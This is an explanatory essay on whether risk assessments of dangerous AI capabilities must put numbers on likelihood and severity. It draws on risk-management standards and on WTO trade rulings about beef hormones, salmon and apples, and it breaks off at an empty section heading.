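# Whether risk assessments of dangerous AI capabilities must quantify the risk

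## What counts as a quantified risk estimate?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Lawmakers increasingly want them to assess the risk as well. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the EU AI Act, California's law SB 53 and developers' commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul all recommend such assessments but largely leave the method open. This leaves room for dispute over whether an assessor must put numbers on the risk or may describe it in words.

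Loose vocabulary makes the dispute harder to follow. The EU's code of practice spells out what the AI Act expects of developers. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code calls for risk estimation that "quantifies both the probability and severity of potential harms", but accepts estimates in qualitative form. A developer could apparently meet a duty to quantify by calling a harm "unlikely". So it helps to define what a quantified estimate measures and what form it takes before asking whether anyone must provide one.

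### Hazard, capability and risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A capability is something an AI model can do, and a dangerous capability is one kind of hazard. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so the same hazard can carry very different risks. For example, the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, an information security manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that an attack over the network is less likely to do damage if a computer system has no outside network connection, whatever flaws the system has.

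The general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), who compare these definitions in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety definition for advanced AI, where protecting human life is the main aim.

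Risk assessment means identifying, estimating and ranking risks. According to NIST, the assessor works out what could go wrong, which weaknesses would allow it, how much harm would follow and how likely that harm is. Deciding how to respond is a separate step.

A dangerous-capability evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, covers only part of this work. Evaluators choose a harmful activity, pick tasks that someone attempting it would have to do, and record how well the model performs them. For cyberattacks, they may give the model a deliberately vulnerable program and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. For biological weapons, they may ask the model technical questions or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some evaluations use a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, so that scores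 are comparable across models. In red-teaming, testers improvise to draw out the worst behaviour they can. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has committed to further safeguards.

A capability test measures the model's performance, but not how many people want to carry out the attack, how good the defences are or how much harm a successful attack would do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make this their main complaint about AI companies' published safety frameworks, which set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risk itself, even though capabilities are only the source of risk. Their companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), describes risk modelling as the missing step, which traces the path from a capability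 to actual harm.

### Five things that can carry a number

The most common number in an AI assessment is a test score, such as the share of tasks that a model completed. A less obvious example is the 50% time horizon, a recent measure of the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The 50% is a success rate on test tasks, not the probability of an event in the world.

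The likelihood of harm means little without a time period. NIST asks assessors to specify one, such as the next six months or the next year, and to estimate the likelihood by combining the chance that someone starts an attack with the chance that the attack causes harm once it has started.

Severity is the amount of harm if the event happens, measured in dollars, deaths or days without electricity. Some harms cannot be converted into a common unit, and for those NIST allows a list of separate values instead of a single total.

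People often confuse likelihood with the assessor's confidence in the estimate. Someone can be almost certain that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might also give an untried method of attack a 50% chance of working because she has no idea. Murray and colleagues record both likelihood and confidence by asking experts for a most likely value and a range around it. Developers often express confidence in words. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

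The limit of acceptable risk, or risk threshold, comes last. In civil aviation, for example, US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years. A regulator or a company has to choose the limit, because no test could show that it is the right one. The assessor's estimate then falls above or below it.

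Murray and colleagues illustrate the goal of their method with a sample claim that uses several of these quantities together: if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, assessors can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The benchmark level is a test score, the 90% is confidence, and the $1 billion combines likelihood and severity into an average yearly loss. The claim doesn't include the limit, which whoever decides on the model's release would have to supply.

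Most published numbers are not estimates of risk. For example, a report might show that a model solved 41 of 50 hacking challenges where its predecessor solved 29, with a margin of error on each score. It might also list 300 hours of expert red-teaming and an average computing cost of $12 per solved challenge. These figures describe the model in useful detail, but they don't estimate how many attacks will follow or what those attacks will cost. The margins of error apply only to the scores.

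Developers' labels for test results can make a measure of capability sound like an estimate of risk. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Both conditions describe what the model can do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the capability led the company to impose stricter isolation and monitoring, among other restrictions. Those precautions may well be right, but the classification gives neither the chance of a serious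 attack nor the damage one would do. Replacing both conditions with a benchmark score of 90% would not supply that information.

A quantified risk estimate attaches a number, a range or a probability distribution to the likelihood of harm, its severity, or both. Quantifying only one leaves a large gap, since a 5% chance of a successful attack could refer to a nuisance or a disaster. Risk can also be estimated without numbers. Among the formats that the EU code accepts, Ziosi and colleagues quote the entry "probability: unlikely" set against "impact: high". This is an estimate of risk because it covers both likelihood and severity, but it isn't quantified.

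### One risk in three forms

NIST sorts assessments into three types. A qualitative assessment uses verbal categories, such as "low" or "very high". A quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning and proportions stay the same in any context, so $30 million is always one and a half times $20 million. A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins, scales or scores whose values have meaning only within the scheme that defines them.

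In an invented example, criminals try a certain attack 20 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected loss, meaning the average over many years, is 20 × 0.02 × $50 million = $20 million a year. If a new AI model raises the success rate to 3% and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises to 20 × 0.03 × $50 million = $30 million a year. Both calculations multiply how often someone tries, how often the attempt works and how much harm results, which are the same three terms that Murray and colleagues use.

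| Form of estimate | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative (a phrase) | Success is unlikely, but the damage would be severe | The risk is moderately higher |
| Semi-quantitative (a band) | Medium: $10 million to $100 million a year | Medium: $10 million to $100 million a year |
| Quantitative (a calculation) | $20 million a year | $30 million a year |

The phrase doesn't make clear whether "unlikely" refers to a single attempt or a year of attempts. A single attempt has a 2% chance of success, but over a year of 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 33%, and the model raises it to about 46%, which few people would call unlikely. "Moderately" is also unclear, since one assessor might use it for a rise of a tenth and another for a tripling. NIST warns that experts who rely on their own experience can reach significantly different ratings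 unless the categories are clearly defined. It recommends writing the reasons beside the rating, and it says that words help decision makers understand the result. Current practice shows the same weakness. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the web forum LessWrong, Anthropic moved its rating of alignment risk (roughly, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", which gives the direction of the change but not its size.

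The band is useful because everyone now knows that the loss is in the tens of millions of dollars. But a model that raised the expected loss from $20 million to $30 million would appear to have changed nothing, because both figures fall in the same band. If the assessor had drawn a boundary at $25 million, the same increase would have looked like a jump to a new level of risk. NIST gives the example of a scale from 0 to 100 with one bin for 36 to 70 and another for 71 to 85, which puts 70 in the same bin as 36 but a different bin from 71. Wide bands can still be appropriate where the evidence supports nothing finer than a factor of ten. They differ from a range that an assessor fits to the specific case, such as "between $22 million and $41 million," which is a quantitative estimate that includes its uncertainty.

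Without the calculation, no one could know that the model adds $10 million a year or weigh that amount against the price of a remedy. On these figures, a safeguard that brought the success rate back to 2% would be worth buying at $4 million a year but not at $15 million. If a regulator had set a limit of $25 million a year, the model would have exceeded it.

The calculation doesn't show the spread of outcomes, among other things. In most years every attack fails and the loss is zero. In other years it is $50 million, $100 million or more, but never $30 million. The chance of losing at least $100 million in a year doubles, from about 6% to about 12%, while the average loss rises by only half. A company that could survive one successful attack but not two would care far more about the doubling.

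It also conceals where the inputs came from. The 3% might come from a careful experiment or from one expert's guess, and it would look the same either way. NIST says that quantification loses much of its rigour when assessors hide subjective judgements in it, and Ziosi and colleagues warn of a false sense of precision. The assumption that everything else stays the same is also questionable. If the model made the attack easy enough to attract new criminals and attempts doubled to 40 a year, the expected loss would be $60 million, and most of the increase would come from a term the assessor had held constant.

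Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make an assessor's errors easier to correct, because a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easy to check against later losses and a forecast that it will rise "significantly" is not. This holds for a tenfold rise, but a precise estimate of a small change in a rare event can be almost as hard to refute as a vague one. In the invented case, the model raises successful attacks from 0.4 to 0.6 a year, and someone who only counted attacks would need roughly seventy years of records to have a good chance of noticing the increase.

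World Trade Organization (WTO) tribunals have had to decide a version of this question since 1998, namely whether a risk assessment without numbers is legally sufficient. The WTO's SPS Agreement, the treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, requires a country that restricts imports on those grounds to base the restriction on a risk assessment.

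## Does trade law require the size of a risk to be stated?

The WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, has held that a government may restrict imports because of a risk it describes only in words. The government must still identify a specific danger, connect it to the product it wants to keep out, and base its case on more than the uncertainty that science can never eliminate. The Appellate Body developed this position over a decade of disputes about beef, salmon and apples.

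In each dispute, a panel first hears the evidence, often with advice from scientists, and either side may then appeal on points of law. The importing government assesses the risk itself or relies on an assessment by another country or an international organisation. The tribunals review whether that assessment supports the restriction, but do not assess the risk themselves.

A government in a trade dispute uses its risk assessment to justify caution, whereas an AI company assessing its own model usually wants to justify a release. An assessment that describes the risk only in words may be enough to support a ban but not a release, so the rulings don't apply directly to AI companies. They are still useful because the tribunals had to separate several demands that people often treat as one when they ask for a number.

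### Two definitions of risk assessment

Under Article 2.2 of the SPS Agreement, a government may restrict trade only as far as necessary to protect life or health, and the restriction must be based on scientific principles and sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.1 also requires a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". Under Article 5.2, assessors must take into account the available scientific evidence, production processes, inspection and testing methods, the prevalence of pests and diseases, environmental conditions and quarantine. Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a government to act provisionally on the information it has, provided that it looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

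None of these articles mentions numbers. The argument about quantification comes from paragraph 4 of Annex A, which defines risk assessment in two ways.

| | Pests and diseases | Food, drink and animal feed |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor evaluates | The likelihood that a pest or disease will enter the country, establish itself or spread | The potential for adverse effects on human or animal health |
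| Where the danger comes from | The pest or disease itself | Additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms |
| Consequences | Biological and economic consequences, as a separate item | No separate item |
| Safeguards | The assessor evaluates the likelihood under the measures that the country might apply | No mention |

The pest definition is close to the ordinary idea of risk, since it covers both likelihood and consequences. It also requires an assessor to compare how likely a disease is to arrive under different measures, such as inspecting every shipment or allowing in only treated fruit.

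The food definition requires less. The assessor must evaluate whether something in food could harm people or animals, but the wording doesn't require her to estimate how likely the harm is. It is slightly odd that a government must judge how likely a foreign disease is to reach its orchards, but not how likely a carcinogen in food is to harm its people.

### The first hormones dispute

The EU, called the European Communities in these cases, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. Three occur naturally, including oestradiol-17β, a form of oestrogen, and three are synthetic. The United States and Canada complained, and a WTO panel ruled against the EU in 1997. The EU lost again on appeal, but the Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) rejected much of what the panel had written about risk.

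The panel had said that an assessor must identify the harmful effects of the hormones and then evaluate the "potential or probability" that those effects would occur. The Appellate Body objected to the word "probability". In paragraph 184, it relied on dictionary definitions to hold that "potential" refers to possibility, while "probability" implies a higher degree of possibility. It concluded that the panel appeared to have introduced a quantitative element into the notion of risk.

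The tribunal was using "probability" in its everyday sense, in which a probable event is one that people expect to happen. A statistician could object that a mathematical probability doesn't have to be high, since an event with a one-in-a-billion chance also has a probability. Still, under the tribunal's reading, an assessor who studies a danger in food has to evaluate whether the harm could occur, but doesn't have to show that it is likely.

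The tribunal's account contains only one estimate of the number of cancers, from Dr Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the panel. He said that about 110,000 of every million women then alive in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases would be related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, meat, plants and fungi. He estimated that one of the 110,000 cases would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogen to promote growth, if farmers used it as prescribed.

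The panel dismissed this figure as a statistical range of "0 to 1 in a million" and not a "scientifically identified risk". The EU objected that the panel was in effect requiring it to quantify the harm. In paragraph 186, the Appellate Body replied that if the panel meant to require a minimum magnitude of risk, nothing in the SPS Agreement supported this. A footnote shows why a risk that hardly any individual would worry about might still matter to a government. If Dr Lucier was right, up to 371 of the 371 million people then living in the EU could get cancer. The footnote applies an estimate about women to the whole population, so about half that number would be closer to what he said, and the cases would be spread over many years, but that is still a substantial number.

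This part of the ruling concerns how large a risk must be before a government may act on it, which is different from whether the government must state the size. A law could require a number but accept any number, however small, or it could set a minimum and let assessors argue in words that a risk exceeds it. The 1998 report rules out a minimum, but paragraph 186 does not expressly settle whether an assessment must include numbers.

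The EU lost even though the record included a numerical estimate of the risk, from Dr Lucier. He had not carried out or supervised studies of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. The studies that did examine such residues had found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The Appellate Body held that his single opinion could not outweigh those studies, although they stated their conclusion in words rather than numbers.

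The tribunal also widened what an assessor may consider. The panel had treated risk assessment as a scientific exercise and left out problems such as farmers giving cattle too much hormone or inspectors failing to notice. In paragraph 187, the tribunal said the panel was wrong if it meant to exclude everything that laboratory methods cannot quantify, because an assessment has to deal with risk in "the real world where people live and work and die". No experiment on a hormone will show how many farmers will misuse it. The ruling therefore matters for any danger that depends on human behaviour, including the misuse of AI models.

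But the EU still had to assess the misuse it was worried about. The Appellate Body found that only one study presented at an EU scientific conference had systematically discussed both misuse and the difficulty of controlling it. That study offered a theoretical framework but did not investigate what was happening at the EU's borders or in the exporting countries. Similarly, the EU's evidence showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not address residues in meat from treated cattle.

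Because of these gaps, the ban failed the test that the tribunal drew from Article 5.1, which is that a risk assessment must reasonably support the restriction. The assessment need not reach a single conclusion, and a government may follow a minority opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. But the research on the specific risk did not support the EU's ban.

### Salmon and apples

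Later in 1998, the Appellate Body applied the pest definition in *Australia – Salmon*, a dispute over Australia's ban on uncooked salmon from Canada. Australia said the ban was meant to keep out fish diseases. The panel had been willing to accept an assessment that contained "some" evaluation of how likely those diseases were to arrive. The Appellate Body rejected that standard because the treaty requires "the evaluation of the likelihood", and scattered remarks about likelihood do not meet that requirement.

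The same passage settled the question the hormones report had left open, by allowing assessors to express likelihood "either quantitatively or qualitatively". The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2008), a later report on the hormones ban, quotes this rule from paragraph 124 of the salmon report. So an assessment must be complete, but it need not be numerical. An assessor who explains in words why each disease is likely or unlikely to arrive may have done a full evaluation, while one who gives a 2% chance for one disease and ignores five others has not.

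A qualitative estimate of risk, such as "negligible", can also count against a government that wants a restriction. Japan restricted apples from the United States to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, and the United States challenged the restrictions. A WTO panel found a large body of good evidence that the risk of apple fruit spreading the disease was "negligible", and concluded that Japan's restrictions were clearly out of proportion to that risk. The Appellate Body upheld that conclusion in *Japan* (2003).

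As a fallback, Japan argued that Article 5.7 allowed it to act provisionally because the evidence was insufficient. The Appellate Body held in paragraph 179 that evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment "in quantitative or qualitative terms". This phrase may refer either to the form of the assessment (numbers or words) or to the amount and quality of the evidence. The second reading would fit the next paragraph, where the Appellate Body cites the panel's finding that researchers had produced "a large quantity" of high-quality evidence.

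The two readings have the same result for a government that cannot produce a number. The salmon ruling established that an adequate assessment can be qualitative. Evidence that doesn't yield a number may still support such an assessment, so the lack of a number doesn't show that the evidence is insufficient.

Japan also argued that Article 5.7 should cover what it called unresolved uncertainty, meaning questions that remain open despite a great deal of research. The Appellate Body disagreed because the article refers to insufficient evidence, which is not the same as uncertainty. Almost any scientific subject has some open questions, and a government that could rely on them would rarely need to complete a risk assessment. The Appellate Body did accept that Article 5.7 can apply when extensive research has not produced reliable results. Fire blight was not such a case, because the experts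 had strong and growing confidence in the evidence.

### When scientists cannot give a number

After losing in 1998, the EU paid for 17 new studies of the six hormones. Its scientific committee reviewed them and other research in opinions published in 1999, 2000 and 2002. In 2003 the EU adopted a directive that permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five. The United States and Canada kept the trade sanctions they had imposed after the first dispute. The EU complained to the WTO that the sanctions should have ended, so the tribunals had to examine whether the new bans were lawful.

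The committee had concluded that oestradiol-17β was a "complete carcinogen", meaning that it both starts tumours and promotes their growth. It was most concerned about children before puberty, whose own hormone levels are very low. It also said the data did not allow a quantitative estimate of the risk from residues in meat, and that it could not set a threshold below which the residues would be safe.

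Assessors can sometimes estimate the risk of a substance even when they can't identify a threshold below which it is safe. They do this by projecting from its effects at high doses to its likely effects at low ones. But the result depends on assumptions about doses at which nobody has observed an effect, and those assumptions were in dispute here. Dr Cogliano, one of the panel's experts, said that the evidence had demonstrated neither the EU's view that no threshold could be identified nor the American and Canadian view that the residues were below one. Each side had interpreted the same data using its own assumption.

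The committee did have numbers for exposure. If farmers misplaced hormone implants or gave the wrong dose, levels of oestradiol and its breakdown products in the meat could be from two to several hundred times as high as in untreated meat. A government might reasonably find that alarming, but it doesn't show how many people would become ill.

The panel asked its experts to what extent the EU's opinions had evaluated the "potential occurrence" of harm. The EU objected that the question imposed a quantitative method taken from the international bodies that set food standards. In paragraph 569, the Appellate Body held that an assessment must give some indication that harm could arise, because the concept of risk would otherwise be meaningless. It added that the assessment does not have to express the risk in numbers or show that it reaches a minimum level.

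The Appellate Body agreed with the EU's view of the law but dismissed this part of its appeal, because the panel had not demanded numbers. The panel could have been asking only whether harm might occur, and other passages in its report supported that reading. The EU had also pointed to the panel's use of the word "magnitude", but the Appellate Body did not regard this as proof that the panel wanted a figure.

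Paragraph 530 states more broadly that a risk assessment can be quantitative or qualitative. The Appellate Body cites paragraph 186 of the 1998 hormones report for this, although that paragraph only rejects a requirement for a minimum magnitude of risk. The salmon report supports the rule more clearly. Together, the rulings cover both of the treaty's definitions of risk assessment, since the salmon dispute concerned the likelihood of disease and the hormones dispute concerned the potential for harm from food.

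The lack of a quantitative estimate does not by itself show whether a risk is very small or the data are too poor to measure it. Three of the experts told the panel that residues of oestradiol-17β posed no appreciable risk of cancer, and that the actual risk was too small to calculate. The EU's committee thought the danger was serious, but it had no figure either, because the data were too poor.

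Dr Guttenplan's evidence also fits the distinction between likelihood and potential. He was among the three who saw no appreciable risk, and he called the evidence that harm would occur weak. Yet he thought the EU had done a thorough job of identifying the potential for harm, and that this potential seemed reasonable. His answer gives little support for a ban if the question is how likely the harm is, but a good deal more under the food definition. The Appellate Body criticised the panel for failing to explain why his testimony did not help the EU.

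### The bans that nobody upheld

The panel had ruled against the EU's permanent ban, and the Appellate Body reversed that finding for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the risk had been quantified. Two of the panel's experts had taken part in the international assessments that the EU was disputing, which gave the EU good reason to doubt their impartiality. The panel had also confused which side had to prove what. It had failed to address evidence that farmers might misuse the hormones, although Dr Guttenplan had said that harm was unlikely if they followed good practice and that the potential for harm might be significant if they did not.

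The panel's most general mistake was to survey the experts' opinions and pick those it found most convincing, as if its job were to decide whether oestradiol-17β was dangerous. The Appellate Body set out a more limited review in paragraph 591. A panel identifies the scientific basis for the restriction and checks that it comes from a respected and qualified source. It then considers whether the government's reasoning is objective and coherent and whether the results of the assessment are strong enough to warrant the restriction, but not whether the assessment is correct.

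After reversing the panel, the tribunal could have applied this test to the ban itself, but it declined because the panel's analysis had too many flaws and the two sides still disagreed about too many of the facts. In paragraph 620, it therefore made no finding on whether the permanent ban was lawful. The 2008 report is good authority for the rule that an assessment need not contain numbers, but it does not provide an example of an assessment that passed without them.

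### What an assessment in words must still show

A government cannot satisfy Article 5.1 by pointing to a general danger. The Appellate Body approved the panel's requirement that the EU evaluate whether the harms it feared could come from residues of oestradiol-17β in meat from treated cattle. It repeated its explanation from the apples dispute that "risk of cancer" has no significance under the treaty until someone names a cause, such as smoking cigarettes.

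The causal link can be fairly loose. In paragraph 562, the Appellate Body held that the EU only had to show that residues from treated cattle were one of the factors contributing to possible harm. The EU did not have to separate their effect from other sources, which would include hormones that people produce themselves. It also did not have to show that anyone had already become ill, or run tests on people.

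This makes it much easier to accept an assessment without numbers. Separating one cause from many others is often the hardest part of a quantitative estimate. Dr Lucier attempted this when he attributed one case of breast cancer out of 110,000 to hormone-treated meat. A similar rule for AI would require an assessor to show how a model could contribute to a cyberattack, but not to work out what share of the damage was due to the model. Such an assessment would be a reasonable basis for taking precautions, though a poor one for deciding how much to spend on them.

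The risk must also be "ascertainable", the tribunal's word in both hormones disputes. Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone, but this permanent doubt does not count as a risk under Article 5.1. The requirement concerns evidence rather than size, so a government could act on a one-in-a-million risk if it had good research on that specific risk, but not on a catastrophe it had merely imagined. The rulings don't say exactly how much evidence is enough, and a purely verbal assessment makes it harder to tell whether a risk meets the requirement.

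### Acting before the evidence is complete

Article 5.7 lets a government act before it can meet these standards, but only if it satisfies all four of the article's conditions. The evidence must be insufficient for a risk assessment, and the government must base its measure on the relevant information it has. It must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

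The EU relied on Article 5.7 for its provisional bans on the other five hormones. Its committee had said that the data did not allow a quantitative estimate for any of the six, yet the EU considered its assessment of oestradiol-17β complete and the others unfinished. The committee cited a substantial body of recent research suggesting that oestradiol-17β causes cancer, but considered the information on the other five inadequate to complete an assessment. Since all six hormones lacked a quantitative estimate, its absence could not have determined which article applied.

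The panel rejected the provisional bans. International experts had already assessed the five hormones, and the panel held that the existing evidence could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called "fundamental precepts" into question. The Appellate Body considered this test much too strict because it seemed to require a scientific revolution. A government may act provisionally if new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the older research still allows a sufficiently objective assessment.

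One study before the panel illustrates the difference. It used a new test for oestradiol, 100 times as sensitive as the usual one, and found much lower levels in children before puberty than scientists had assumed. If children produce less of the hormone, the same residue in meat adds proportionally more to what they already have. The panel was not convinced, partly because the study covered only oestradiol and other scientists had not yet validated the method. The Appellate Body said that the study did not have to overturn the earlier research, and that the panel should have looked further into what it might mean for the other five hormones. It also reversed the panel on the provisional bans, and again could not decide whether they were lawful.

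Even under Article 5.7, a government must have some information that points to a risk, and it should be able to say what is missing and how it plans to find out. The Appellate Body described insufficient evidence as temporary, lasting until the government obtains what it needs, although it does not expect the government to guarantee results. It is sensible to treat an assessor who says that a risk cannot yet be estimated in the same way. She may be right, and waiting for an estimate may be dangerous, but she has a duty to keep looking for the missing evidence.

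### Does this leave too much room for protectionism?

If a government can ban goods without stating how dangerous they are, it can easily use bans to protect its own producers. It can find a respected scientist with a worrying minority opinion, describe the danger in words and announce that it will accept no risk. Exporters will struggle to show that the ban is excessive, because there is no estimate of the risk to compare it with. The EU's stated aim in the hormones dispute was "no (avoidable) risk", and a government with that aim could justify almost any ban once it had some evidence of potential harm.

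In 2008, the United States and Canada warned that policy choices had no place in what should be an objective scientific evaluation. Canada also argued that the EU's evidence contained no quantitative or qualitative analysis of the risk, because the EU had not shown that oestradiol-17β damages genes in living animals. If Canada was right, adding a number would not have been enough to fix the EU's assessment.

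The best reply is that a duty to quantify would do little to stop a determined protectionist. The SPS Agreement lets each country choose how much risk to accept (its "appropriate level of protection"). A country that accepts no risk could ban beef over a one-in-a-million risk, and stating the figure might only make the ban look more scientific. The duty would be hardest to meet where data are scarce, as they often are for new dangers, so it would hinder an honest government facing an unfamiliar toxin more than a dishonest one with a large research budget.

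Other parts of the treaty deal with protectionism more directly. Article 2.3 prohibits arbitrary discrimination between countries and disguised restrictions on trade. Article 5.5 prohibits a government from demanding much more safety in one situation than in another without good reason, if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction. Article 5.6 prohibits measures that restrict trade more than the country's chosen level of protection requires. The Appellate Body added in 2008 that this chosen level may affect what an assessor needs to study but must not determine the result. It is also somewhat reassuring that the EU, Australia and Japan all lost disputes without any tribunal insisting on a number.

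The reply works less well for governments that are sincere but mistaken about how large a risk is. If the only descriptions of the risks are phrases such as "potential for adverse effects", it is hard to tell whether a country treats two dangers consistently, or whether a milder measure would protect it just as well. In the second hormones dispute, the EU banned a risk it considered serious, though experts thought it too small to calculate. No rule obliged the EU to offer even a rough range, which would have shown how far apart they were. Australia later tried to make its judgements more precise by tying verbal ratings to ranges of numbers, and New Zealand challenged the result at the WTO.

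## What happens when a verbal judgement is turned into a number?

In 2006 Biosecurity Australia, the agency that assessed quarantine risks for the Australian government, finished a study of apple imports from New Zealand. The assessors assigned a range of probabilities to each word for likelihood, so "negligible" meant a probability from zero to one in a million. New Zealand challenged the resulting restrictions, and a WTO panel ruled against Australia. The WTO Appellate Body upheld the panel's findings on the risk assessment in *Australia* (2010). The ranges had made the assessors' reasoning much easier to check, but they had also given New Zealand something new to challenge.

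Australia, which has no fire blight, banned New Zealand apples in 1921 after the disease became established in Auckland. New Zealand asked for access to the Australian market in 1986, 1989 and 1995 without success, and its fourth request, in 1999, led to the 2006 study. The study recommended allowing imports under strict conditions. To keep out fire blight, for example, the apples had to come from orchards with no symptoms of the disease, and packing houses had to disinfect them.

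The decision to use numbers was partly political. According to the New Zealand Government's *Appellee Submission of New Zealand* (2010), numbers first appeared in a 2004 draft, after an Australian Senate inquiry recommended them. Australia said it wanted to make the analysis more transparent and objective. New Zealand also complained that the assessment team, which decided by consensus, included an apple grower who had chaired an industry group opposed to the imports.

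### From orchard to outbreak

The assessors broke the path of the disease into steps, eight of which covered an apple's journey from a New Zealand orchard to its arrival in Australia. Bacteria might contaminate clean fruit at some steps and disappear at others. The assessors added up the probabilities of ten possible routes through these steps and estimated that 3.9% of the imported apples would carry the bacteria.

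An infested apple does harm only if the bacteria reach a suitable plant. The assessors therefore paired five places where apples might end up, such as wholesalers and homes, with four groups of plants, such as commercial orchards and garden trees. For each of the 20 pairs, they estimated how often the apples and plants would be close together and how likely the bacteria were to pass from a discarded apple to a plant. They also estimated how likely the disease was to establish itself and spread. A computer program then combined these values with the expected number of apples.

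At each step the assessors could enter a single number or a range. They often chose one of six ranges, each tied to a word.

| Word | The event would... | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | be very likely to occur | 70% to 100% |
| Moderate | occur with an even probability | 30% to 70% |
| Low | be unlikely to occur | 5% to 30% |
| Very low | be very unlikely to occur | 0.1% to 5% |
| Extremely low | be extremely unlikely to occur | one in a million to 0.1% |
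| Negligible | almost certainly not occur | zero to one in a million |

The program put the likelihood that fire blight would enter and spread within a year in the "very low" range. The assessors judged the consequences in words alone and rated them "high". They looked up this combination in a risk matrix, a table that gives an overall rating for each pair of likelihood and consequences, and got a risk of "low". Australia accepts a "very low" risk but not a "low" one, so it required precautions.

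### "Negligible" for 150 million apples

The range for "negligible" mattered most when the assessors estimated how likely bacteria were to pass from an infested apple to a plant. They used it for all 20 pairs, with a uniform distribution, which treats every value between zero and one in a million as equally likely and so has a mean of 5 in 10 million. Powell (2013), in *How to Model a Negligible Probability*, compares this with the panel's preferred triangular distribution, in which zero is the most likely value and larger values become steadily less likely. The triangular distribution's mean is a third of the maximum, or 3.3 in 10 million.

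Both figures are small, but the assessors expected Australia to import between 50 million and 400 million apples a year, most likely 150 million. An event with a 5-in-10-million chance of happening to each of 150 million apples would happen about 75 times a year, or about 50 times using the triangular mean. These totals are too high for fire blight, because only the infested apples could pass on the disease.

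| Apples imported in a year | Infested apples (3.9%) | Expected transfers, uniform | Expected transfers, triangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.95 million | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 150 million | 5.85 million | 2.9 | 1.95 |
| 400 million | 15.6 million | 7.8 | 5.2 |

The table gives each infested apple one chance to pass on the bacteria and ignores the rest of the model, including whether the apple ends up near a suitable plant, so it doesn't predict outbreaks. But it does show that an event that "would almost certainly not occur" with a single apple could be expected two or three times in a year of trade, which is what the decision concerned.

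New Zealand argued that the ranges came from a different context and that nobody had explained why they suited a product traded in such large numbers. The Appellate Body agreed that the volume of trade makes a great difference. If Australia imported 1,000 cattle a year instead of 150 million apples, the same uniform distribution would imply one event every 2,000 years.

Powell points out that the panel noted the mean of the uniform distribution but not that of the triangular one. Using the triangular distribution instead lowers the estimate by only a third, so if it is the right correction, the bias "appears modest".

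New Zealand's own figures support him. New Zealand calculated that Australia's model implied an outbreak about once every 22 years, or a chance of roughly 4.5% a year. Lowering that chance by a third gives 3%, or one outbreak every 33 years. Both figures are in the "very low" range, so the matrix would still have given a risk of "low" and Australia would still have required precautions.

But New Zealand wanted a much larger correction. It argued that if "negligible" had run from zero to one in 100 million, the model would have implied an outbreak about once every 2,220 years. That is in the "extremely low" range, where the matrix puts the risk at "very low", so Australia would have had no reason to restrict the apples.

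The chance that the true value is higher than New Zealand's proposed maximum is 99% under the uniform distribution and 98% under the triangular one. The result therefore depended far more on the top of the range than on the shape of the distribution, and the panel found that the assessors had not properly justified the top. The assessors' policy was to use uniform distributions when they lacked the information to choose a most likely value, so in effect they had turned a lack of information into near certainty that New Zealand was wrong.

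The Appellate Body did not work out whether a better range would have changed the result. It could have done so only by choosing a range of its own, and tribunals are not supposed to do the assessment themselves. It held that a flawed link between words and numbers could distort the final rating, and that flaws which magnified the risk were enough by themselves to invalidate the restrictions. This seems harsh if the error made no difference.

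### What experts have to explain

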